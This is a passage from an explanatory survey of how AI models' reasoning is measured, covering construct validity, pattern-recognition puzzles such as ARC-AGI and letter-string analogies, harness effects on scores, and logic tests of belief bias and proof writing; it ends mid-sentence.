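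In real studies, scores can depend more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in two ways, by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, while classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Classmates tended to rate the same children as both courteous and honest, whatever the word-association test showed.

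Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, compared how the benchmarks ranked the models, and found strong method effects. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether an AI judge scored the benchmark, a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings. Format and concept partly coincide in these benchmarks, so the analysis cannot separate them completely.

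Comparing results across benchmarks can also show that a test is mislabelled. Results on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

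Passing the comparisons does not prove that a test is valid either. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, found an average correlation of 0.738 when different methods measured the same symptom and 0.309 when the same method measured different symptoms, but it warns that these figures do not independently confirm validity. All the methods could, for instance, rely on the same misleading cue for a given symptom.

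Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, identify other weaknesses in the original method. It had no formal statistical tests, mixed real differences with measurement error, and blurred the line between capacity and method. For example, the ability to follow formatting instructions is an unwanted influence on logic test scores but a useful skill in an office assistant. More elaborate statistical models address some of these problems, but the most complete one often fails to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data designed to fit it. Marsh and colleagues instead measure each combination of capacity and method with several indicators and then formally test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons.

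### Correcting for unreliable tests

Measurement error usually makes correlations look smaller than they are. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests. If logic and creativity scores correlate at 0.56 and each test has a reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. The two capacities look hard to tell apart at 0.80, even though the observed correlation was only moderate.

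The corrected figure depends heavily on the reliabilities, and would be only 0.62 if they were really 0.90. Running a model repeatedly on the same questions can overstate reliability, because it captures the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the examiner chose. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, says the correction can show whether a low correlation comes from measurement error but is no substitute for precise measurement. The correction also doesn't remove method effects. In the invented matrix it raises 0.35 to 0.41 and 0.70 to 0.82, so format still dominates.

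### How often AI researchers make these checks

Most benchmark developers do not build a matrix. In Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, only 35% of the articles compared the new benchmark with others on similar topics, the first step in checking convergent validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that listed failures of construct validity among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking.

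*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined 50 cases in which researchers used language models as measuring instruments. The researchers checked convergent validity in 38 cases and reported no validation in 8. Of the 42 cases with some validation, 28 covered only one aspect of validity. Convergent checks are easier to pass than discriminant ones, and the tests in the invented matrix would pass if only the 0.35 were checked.

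*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that capability benchmarks should undergo both checks. By its standard, reasoning scores should be uncorrelated with theoretically distinct abilities such as social intelligence. That seems too strict, since people's scores on even quite different mental tests correlate positively. Campbell and Fiske ask only that tests of different capacities correlate less than tests of the same capacity.

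Another obstacle is the shortage of models to test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix for personality-like traits. But with 25 models, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.65, and a correlation of 0.70 has one from about 0.42 to 0.86. Even the large contrast in the invented example would be uncertain, more so if several models came from the same developer and resembled one another. Desai and colleagues released their data partly to make these checks easier, since a developer can now run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results.

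### Whether tests made for people work on models

Psychological tests often have decades of validation evidence, but that evidence comes from people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that validation studies should use a sample that represents the test's intended population. Language models are not part of that population.

*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. Its main objection concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that test items relate to a capacity in the same way in people and in AI systems. For example, a reasoning puzzle might involve counting the letters in a word. People can do this easily, but a language model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. A person and a model that reason equally well could therefore get different scores.

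There is evidence that psychological questionnaires do not transfer from people to models. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological instruments to 56 models. Such instruments often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. Correlations between the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation among models and 9 to 16% among people. This is less of a problem for tests of logic, because a model cannot find the right answers by agreeing with everything.

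A model that closely matches human answers may not produce them the way people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise claims about Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, which its developers took as a sign that it shares something with human cognition. But on one decision task, other language models given only a description of the task's structure matched human behaviour about as well. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like answers.

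*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that a human test may fit models poorly because its method is wrong for them, rather than because they lack the capacity, and proposes redesigning the test. Measurement invariance is also a demanding standard. *GYROval* notes that some researchers consider its strict form excessive, and that a well-known index of human values fails to meet it even across cultures.

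How much invariance a test needs depends on the claim. New logic problems with checkable answers can show whether a model can derive valid conclusions, even if it solves them differently from people. Saying that the model has more logical ability than the average person requires a test on which the same ability produces the same expected score in both. A weaker form of invariance, in which items measure the capacity equally well in both groups but may be easier for one, would let researchers compare how capacities relate to one another, but not their levels. Whether logic and creativity are separate in AI systems is a question about such relations, and answering it requires scores from AI systems.

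## Testing pattern recognition

"Pattern recognition" covers both recognising a known category and finding a new rule. The same test can measure either, depending partly on who takes it, because someone who has practised thousands of number series may just recognise the type. An AI model's training data may include thousands of similar puzzles, so researchers who want to test rule-finding keep trying to build puzzles unlike any the model could have been trained on.

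### Four puzzles and their solutions

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised puzzles with six pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver has to say what distinguishes the two sides. In an easy one, every picture on the left contains a large shape and every picture on the right a small one, while the kind of shape and its position vary. The solver already knows the concepts "large" and "small" and only has to discover that size is the relevant feature.

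Each problem in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from 1938, is a grid of figures with the last one missing. Suppose the top row contains one circle, two circles and three circles, the middle row contains one, two and three squares, and the bottom row contains one triangle and two triangles. The shape stays the same along each row and the number goes up by one, so the missing figure is three triangles. The solver usually picks the answer from a set of options.

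Letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s, test pattern recognition without pictures. If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that such problems have no single correct answer, though people generally agree on one. The answer ijke follows the rule "replace the last letter with e", which fits the example equally well.

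The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids of coloured cells, before and after some change, and must draw the "after" grid for a new case. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler collection in the same format, each "before" grid is a row of coloured cells and each "after" grid is a single cell in the colour of the row's middle cell.

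All four puzzles test rule-finding if they are new to the solver. Bongard problems and Raven's matrices also test vision, letter-string puzzles require knowing the alphabet, and ARC-AGI requires the solver to build an answer cell by cell. The solver has to state the rule only in Bongard problems; in the other three, only the result of applying the rule is scored, so a solver can get the point with a different rule.

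### Shuffled and invented alphabets

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early language model, beat the average university student on most types of letter-string problem. But the ordinary alphabet appears very often in training data, so the model may have been continuing familiar sequences. Lewis and Mitchell tested this possibility by changing the alphabet.

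They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with a short "alphabet" of other symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. If e and m trade places, for example, m comes after d and e comes after l, so abcd changes to abcm and ijkl should change to ijke. The rule is the same, so a solver who understands it should do about as well as before.

Lewis and Mitchell gave these problems to 263 people and three models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-3.5 35% and GPT-4 45%. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models often lacked the robustness of human analogy-making. On harder problems, such as those in which the second string was longer or ran backwards, the contrast was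 weaker, with people getting 36% right and GPT-4 27%.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replied to an earlier version of these tests. To use a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code, which it used only to look up positions, it did about as well as people. Webb and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures came from difficulty with counting, not with analogy.

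However, their comparison changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without code, but it had no such instruction when it used code. It then usually wrote a long chain of thought, which may have helped it find the rule as well as the positions. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, although doing this once is easier than doing it for every letter in a problem.

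Lewis and Mitchell also used number versions of Raven's matrices, such as a grid with the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, where the answer is 6. When they moved the blank from the last cell to a random one, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Counting does not explain this drop, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a simple grid. A plausible reason is that a model trained to predict what comes next can continue a pattern more easily than it can fill a gap in one. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so unfamiliar symbols alone do not prevent a model from finding a rule.

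We can infer little from these results about the best current models, because Lewis and Mitchell did not test models that reason at length before answering. Some models that do reason this way still appear to be weak at counting. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) on 1,600 new grid puzzles. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of something but only 33% on puzzles about counting.

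*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses the altered alphabets as a pure test of fluid reasoning to compare with creativity scores. If Webb and colleagues are even partly right, the test also measures the ability to keep track of positions in a list.

### Answer options that give the answer away

Before language models could attempt such puzzles, researchers trained neural networks specifically to solve them. Training takes far more puzzles than people can draw, so the researchers wrote programs to generate them. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind published one of the first large tests of this kind. Houser reports in *DeepMind created an IQ test for AI* that the networks solved 75% of new matrices that followed the kinds of rule they had trained on. They did very badly on other kinds, even when the only change was from dark objects to light ones.

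The program that generated RAVEN, a 2019 collection of matrix puzzles, made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. This was a flaw, because a network could learn to find the right answer by comparing the options, without looking at the matrix. Suppose the right answer is three large black triangles, and the wrong options are two large black triangles, three small black triangles, three large grey triangles and three large black squares. Most options show three shapes, most show large shapes, most show black shapes and most show triangles, but only the right answer has all four of these features.

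When the wrong options in a multiple-choice test resemble the right one more than they resemble each other, a model can use this as a clue to the answer. Test designers can remove the clue by making the wrong options differ from each other as much as they differ from the right one. They can also ask the solver to produce the answer, as ARC-AGI does, so that there are no options to compare. A simple check for any multiple-choice test is to hide the question and see whether the model still does better than guessing.

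### Seeing the figures and finding the rule

A model that fails a visual puzzle may have misread the figures or missed the rule. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, built a set of tests modelled on the Wechsler scale, the standard IQ test for adults. In one, the model completes an abstract pattern, as in Raven's matrices. In another, it says what is missing from a picture, which requires knowing what the complete scene should look like and is therefore closer to recognition. A third gives the same problems about balanced scales either as pictures or in words. These are the percentages of right answers for four of the six Gemini models they tested, from oldest to newest:

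| Test | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the pattern | 28.9 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Find what is missing | 53.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |
| Balance the scales, in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Balance the scales, in words | 46.2 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that abstract visual reasoning improved while visual-perceptual organisation "remained largely stagnant", and they suspect a basic limit in how the models work. The stagnation is real up to 2.5 Flash, but the score for finding what is missing then rose by 26 points, and the newest model did equally well on both tests. The full series therefore does not support a claim of stagnation, although each test has fewer than 50 questions, so the margins of error are more than ten points either way.

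The scales test separates seeing from reasoning better because both versions use the same equations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points lower with pictures, which suggests that it lost marks because it had trouble reading the figures. The difference had disappeared for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though its scores were close to the maximum.

Models still do poorly on some other puzzles. *VRIQ* (2026) checks whether a model describes the figures correctly and whether it answers better when given verified information about them. The leading 2026 models scored between 55% and 85% at rotating abstract figures, but averaged only 35% on problems that involve imagining objects in three dimensions. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26% at completing abstract sequences, about the same as much weaker models, which were close to guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80% at completing patterns in the other study therefore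 doesn't show a general ability to find visual rules. The two tests may differ in difficulty or in how clearly they present the figures, but judging the model by either one alone would be badly misleading.

Asking the model for its rule is another way to find the source of an error. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 ConceptARC puzzles and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right when it received the puzzles as tables of numbers, but only 6% when it received them as images. With images and the ability to run code, it got 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It had found some rules that it could not apply, often because it misjudged the size of the grid. Beger and colleagues report that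 studies of Bongard problems also attribute models' poor results more to vision than to reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong rules

The opposite problem also occurred, where a correct grid came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. This happened with about 27% of o3's correct grids when it worked from tables of numbers, and with about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and about 7% of people's.

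On the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by code number and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. The code numbers are arbitrary labels, so this rule doesn't always find the middle colour. It gives 4 for a row coded 2, 4, 7, where 4 is in the middle, but also for 7, 2, 4, where the middle colour is 2. The rule fitted all the examples and happened to produce the right answer in the test, so an examiner who looked only at the grid would have given Claude full marks.

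The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because people saw coloured pictures while the models saw numbers, which makes rules about numbers more likely. About 19% of people's rules for correct grids were also missing or too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used to solve the puzzle, although Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. An unintended rule can still be a good one that fits the examples perfectly well, as the answer "square" does in the shape puzzle.

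To test models without relying on what they report, Mondorf and colleagues gave ten test grids for each puzzle instead of the usual few, so that a rule that works by luck would probably fail on at least one. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest average at 63% of grids, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model got either all ten grids or none right on each puzzle, its two percentages would be the same. If Qwen3.5-27B instead had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. The results suggest that the models fully solved some puzzles, and on many others had a partly correct rule or made mistakes in applying a correct one.

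### ARC-AGI scores from 2020 to 2026

In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, and a preview version of o3 then reached 88% on a different hidden set. By November 2026 several models had reached 98.5%, according to *Results*, the score list of ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

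ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize put the best commercial model at 37.6% at the end of that year's competition. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026.

Some of this progress may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful ones. The hidden puzzles would still be new, but the model would have seen so many similar ones that it would hardly need to find a new rule. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. It found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC-AGI's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any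 colours. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much of its score came from that knowledge.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. For each level, the examiner divides the number of actions a typical successful person takes by the number the model takes, then squares the result, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Most of the games are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

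At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would not necessarily finish them all.

### What a 37-point difference measures

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's score list. Scores on this test depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

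ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two set-ups for an earlier OpenAI model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up (%) | Adapted set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores in the two set-ups were 62.7% and 99.9%. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed almost no extra reasoning to do well. In the standard one, it did worse at low reasoning effort than with reasoning turned off. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking into the visible notes, which it keeps.

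The missing points in the standard set-up mostly reflect how well the model retains what it has found or selects what to write down. They do not show an inability to find rules, since the same model can evidently work out the games. The adapted set-up is closer to the human baseline conditions, because the human players could remember their earlier moves.

The scoring also makes the difference harder to interpret. A model could get about 63% by finishing every level with roughly 26% more actions than a typical successful person, or by playing some games perfectly and failing others. A model that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it uses extra actions, and squaring the ratio lowers its score further.

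There are good reasons to keep the standard set-up. It gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should manage under those conditions. Adapted software can also solve part of the problem for the model. In the foundation's early tests, a harness with hand-written strategies raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Preserving a model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no information about the games.

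The choice of set-up also matters when comparing models. On ARC Prize's score list, GPT-6.2 is slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 97.72%, but the list does not separate results by set-up. A two-point gap means little if only one model played with its hidden reasoning preserved.

The adapted score is better evidence of whether a system can find new rules, while the standard score is more useful for judging how well it manages its own notes. Neither score isolates rule-finding, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 also has to explore, guess the goal and plan. A low score on the older grid puzzles was more direct evidence that a system had failed to find or apply a rule.

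### Whether one kind of puzzle is enough

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that nobody has shown that ARC-AGI scores correlate with fluid reasoning or the general factor of intelligence in people, even though many treat ARC-AGI as a general test of fluid reasoning. The puzzles resemble Raven's matrices, which do correlate with the general factor, but this doesn't show that ARC-AGI scores would too, because ARC-AGI solvers have to construct the answer and search through more possibilities.

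Arkoudas and Batzoglou also argue that no single test made of figures, however good, could represent fluid reasoning. Figure puzzles mainly test induction, while fluid reasoning in the CHC model includes deduction and reasoning with quantities as well. They add that leaving out language is a strange choice for a test of language models, since people do much of their reasoning in words.

This objection does not count against ARC-AGI as a test of induction. But performance on induction also varies with the material. Unfamiliar symbols make GPT-4 much worse at letter-string problems but barely affect its performance on matrices. A high score on coloured grids is therefore good evidence that a model can find rules in coloured grids, but examiners need results from words, numbers and other kinds of picture before they can call it a general ability to find patterns. The same caution applies to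 Beaty and colleagues, who use letter strings alone to represent fluid reasoning.

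## Testing logical inference

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion if a premise is false. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives the example "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk". The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is false only because the first premise is false. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" consists of true statements but is invalid. The same form of argument would prove that mice are flowers, since mice need water too. Plausibility differs from both truth and validity because it depends on what the reader already believes.

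Logic looks like the easiest of the four capacities to test because a program can mark the answers. If an argument is built from three simple statements, there are only eight combinations of true and false for the program to check. The argument is valid if none of them makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

### What else a logic score measures

Ordinary language reduces this advantage. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that "Tom is tall and thin" implies "Tom is tall" whatever the words mean, while "Tom is thin" implies "Tom is not overweight" only for a reader who knows what "thin" means. "Some students passed" suggests in conversation that others failed, but in logic everyone may have passed. In many language benchmarks, ordinary readers decide what follows from a text, so a model can gain points by copying their mistakes.

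Problem types can also be too familiar. A classical syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each with one of four forms ("all", "no", "some" or "some are not"), and its terms can be arranged in four ways, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 types. Textbooks list the valid ones, so a model could recall the answer instead of inferring it. Long arguments also test memory, since a solver who understands every step may still lose track of an assumption. Psychologists have paid most attention to familiar content, and their standard design for studying it works equally well on models.

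### Crossing validity with belief

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students valid and invalid syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. In one valid problem, the premises are that no cigarettes are cheap and that some addictive things are cheap, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid but changes the conclusion to one that is hard to believe, that some cigarettes are not addictive. Swapping them only in the premises keeps the believable conclusion but makes the argument invalid.

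The table shows how often people accepted each kind of conclusion, along with two indices computed from those rates. The validity index is the average acceptance rate for valid conclusions minus the average for invalid ones, and the belief index is the average acceptance rate for believable conclusions minus the average for unbelievable ones.

| | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
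|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable (%) | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable (%) | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable (%) | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable (%) | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Validity index | 19 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| Belief index | 65 | 38.5 | 49.5 |

In the first experiment, for example, the validity index is 69 − 50 = 19 and the belief index is 92 − 27 = 65. A perfect logician would score 100 on validity and 0 on belief, someone who relied only on belief would score the reverse, and someone who accepted everything would score 0 on both. These students used logic, but belief influenced them more in every experiment. In the third experiment, the belief index was still 49.5, even though the instructions stressed that students should say "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed.

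In the first experiment, people were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. A single accuracy score would have hidden this difference, and an examiner could have moved that score anywhere between those two figures by changing the mix of problems.

Belief also had more influence on invalid arguments (84 points in the first experiment) than on valid ones (46 points). Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a believable conclusion without checking it, and look at the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. Alternatively, people may think a conclusion only has to be consistent with the premises, rather than follow from them. The materials may also have contributed, because readers rated the "unbelievable" conclusions only slightly below the middle of the scale. Poddar and colleagues also report the criticism that differences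 between percentages are hard to compare when they start from different levels. For example, a rise from 8% to 46% may not reflect the same change in reasoning as a rise from 54% to 92%.

In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. About half of those who accepted the first also accepted the second, and so did about half of those who rejected the first. A single item of this kind is therefore almost useless for measuring whether a particular person reasons logically.

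### Belief bias in language models

Language models showed a similar bias, first reported in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). In the journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested several models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, on newly written problems. In the simplest task, the premise might state that puddles are bigger than seas, and the solver had to choose whether seas were bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models did well at this whether or not the answer was believable. With syllogisms, which are harder, both were much more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

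In newer models the bias ranges from severe to almost absent. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and found that accuracy was 10.8 points higher, on average, when logic and belief agreed. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 points for one of the weaker ones. But half of the syllogisms contain made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers classified all their conclusions as unbelievable. A valid argument about blargs therefore counts as a conflict between logic and belief, although nobody has beliefs about blargs. If the models treated these items neutrally, the average gap understates the effect of real beliefs, perhaps by half. The result for the best models is more reliable, because a model that judges nearly every argument correctly can show little bias however the items are classified.

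Poddar and colleagues also conclude that models are good at formal logic but struggle to judge plausibility. Their method can't show this, because they asked the models only whether each conclusion followed from its premises, then scored the same answers again as if they had asked whether the conclusion was believable. A model that answered the actual question perfectly would do badly on the second scoring.

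Extra reasoning seems to help with a related bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite evidence against it (confirmation bias). *DERELAB* (2026) tested for this bias in defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. Several models correctly answered that a new fact weakened a conclusion but answered in the same turn that the conclusion still held. A test with only one of these questions would have missed the inconsistency.

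Tools can improve a score without improving the model's logic. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 contest on syllogisms whose ranking rewarded both high accuracy and a low content effect. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), used a small model that reasoned poorly and had a strong content effect. The model became useful when it only translated each syllogism into formulas and a separate program, a theorem prover, worked out whether the conclusion followed. A high score for this system would therefore show little about the model's own inference.

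### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The solver must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D but pick 3 instead of 7. Under 10% of people get it right, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). Even academic mathematicians got less than half of such problems right in a study that Lampinen and colleagues cite.

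People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The correct choice has the same logical form, but people may find it in a different way, since anyone who has seen a barman ask for identification knows whom to check. The question also changes, because a 16-year-old with a beer breaks the rule but doesn't show that it is false. Some psychologists believe that people have specialised reasoning for obligations and permissions, in which case the drinking version tests that ability and not general logic.

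Abe and colleagues gave models 80 problems with rules about obligations, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood, and 80 with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine models did better on the obligation problems. Without worked examples, Qwen3-32B got 98.8% right on obligations and 60% on arbitrary rules, and gpt-oss-120b got 100% and 70%. Both are reasoning models, so writing out intermediate steps did not remove the difference. However, these are open-weight models and not the strongest available.

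Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of rule, but the obligations were also the only sensible rules, so the difference could instead come from whether a rule made sense. To tell these explanations apart, an examiner would need sensible rules without an obligation ("if there is blood, the nurse wears gloves") and senseless rules with one ("if the number is odd, the letter must be a capital").

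Their use of negation is more informative. Some people seem to choose the cards that the rule mentions and ignore the word "not", which psychologists call matching bias. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number does not have a capital letter on the back. The correct choice is the odd number and the capital, which someone who overlooked "not" would also choose. In the obligation problems, Llama 3.3 70B always chose the card that contradicted the second half of the rule when the rule named what was on that card, but only 47.5% of the time when it did not. If every rule had been negated like the one above, the model would have appeared to use logic that it may not have used.

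### Proofs without content

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid meaningful content altogether in PROOFGRID, a set of 15 tasks given to 24 models. Most tasks use NDL, a proof language simple enough to describe in a few pages of the prompt. Statements are letters such as A and B, joined by "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if", and each line of a proof must apply a named rule to something already established. A few other tasks use plain equations.

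Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if not A then C" and "if C then D", and the goal is "B or D". The proof has two cases, and a program can check every line of it. If A is true, then B follows, and so does "B or D". If A is false, then C follows, then D, and again "B or D". Since A must be either true or false, the goal holds.

The models worked with such proofs in four ways. They wrote 400 proofs from scratch and checked 300 finished ones, half of them faulty. For another 300, they restored individual formulas and rule names that the examiners had hidden behind masks, and in 200 more they filled gaps where whole passages were missing. These are the percentages that six of the models got right:

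| Model | Writing, strict | Writing, lenient | Checking | Masks | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 94 | 98 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 92 | 89 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 90 | 81 | 75 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 57 | 79 | 49 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 23 | 5 | 1 |

The lenient marking, which also applies to masks and gaps, repairs slips such as a missing bracket or "B and A" in place of "A and B", but still rejects steps that don't follow. It raised writing scores by 19 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34 points to such slips, so its strict score mostly reflects trouble with an unfamiliar notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that even a brilliant logician would make mistakes in a new language, but that following a few clearly stated rules is arguably part of reasoning too. The lenient score is the better measure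 of logical inference alone.

In the checking task, a model that rejected a proof had to identify the first error and its type. GPT-4o scored 51% when only its yes-or-no verdict counted, about the level of random guessing, and 23% on the full task.

Because the problems use meaningless letters, a model can't use what it knows about whales or prime numbers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that this explains why o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on a well-known American maths competition, came in the bottom half here. It scored 79% at checking proofs, which suggests that part of the problem was writing in NDL. Knowledge of logic still helps, since logic textbooks teach proof by cases and similar techniques. Knowing how proofs are usually written also helps a model restore masked parts. If the second line of a proof derives "if B then A" from "A if and only if B", the hidden first line probably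 derives "if A then B", because authors rarely derive the same thing twice, though logic would allow it.

The standard problems are small. Three quarters of those in the writing task contain at most three letters. In a harder division with more complex problems, o3 wrote 22% of the proofs correctly and o4-mini 6%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also made sets of 50 much longer proofs, most of them several hundred lines, for four of the strongest models at the time:

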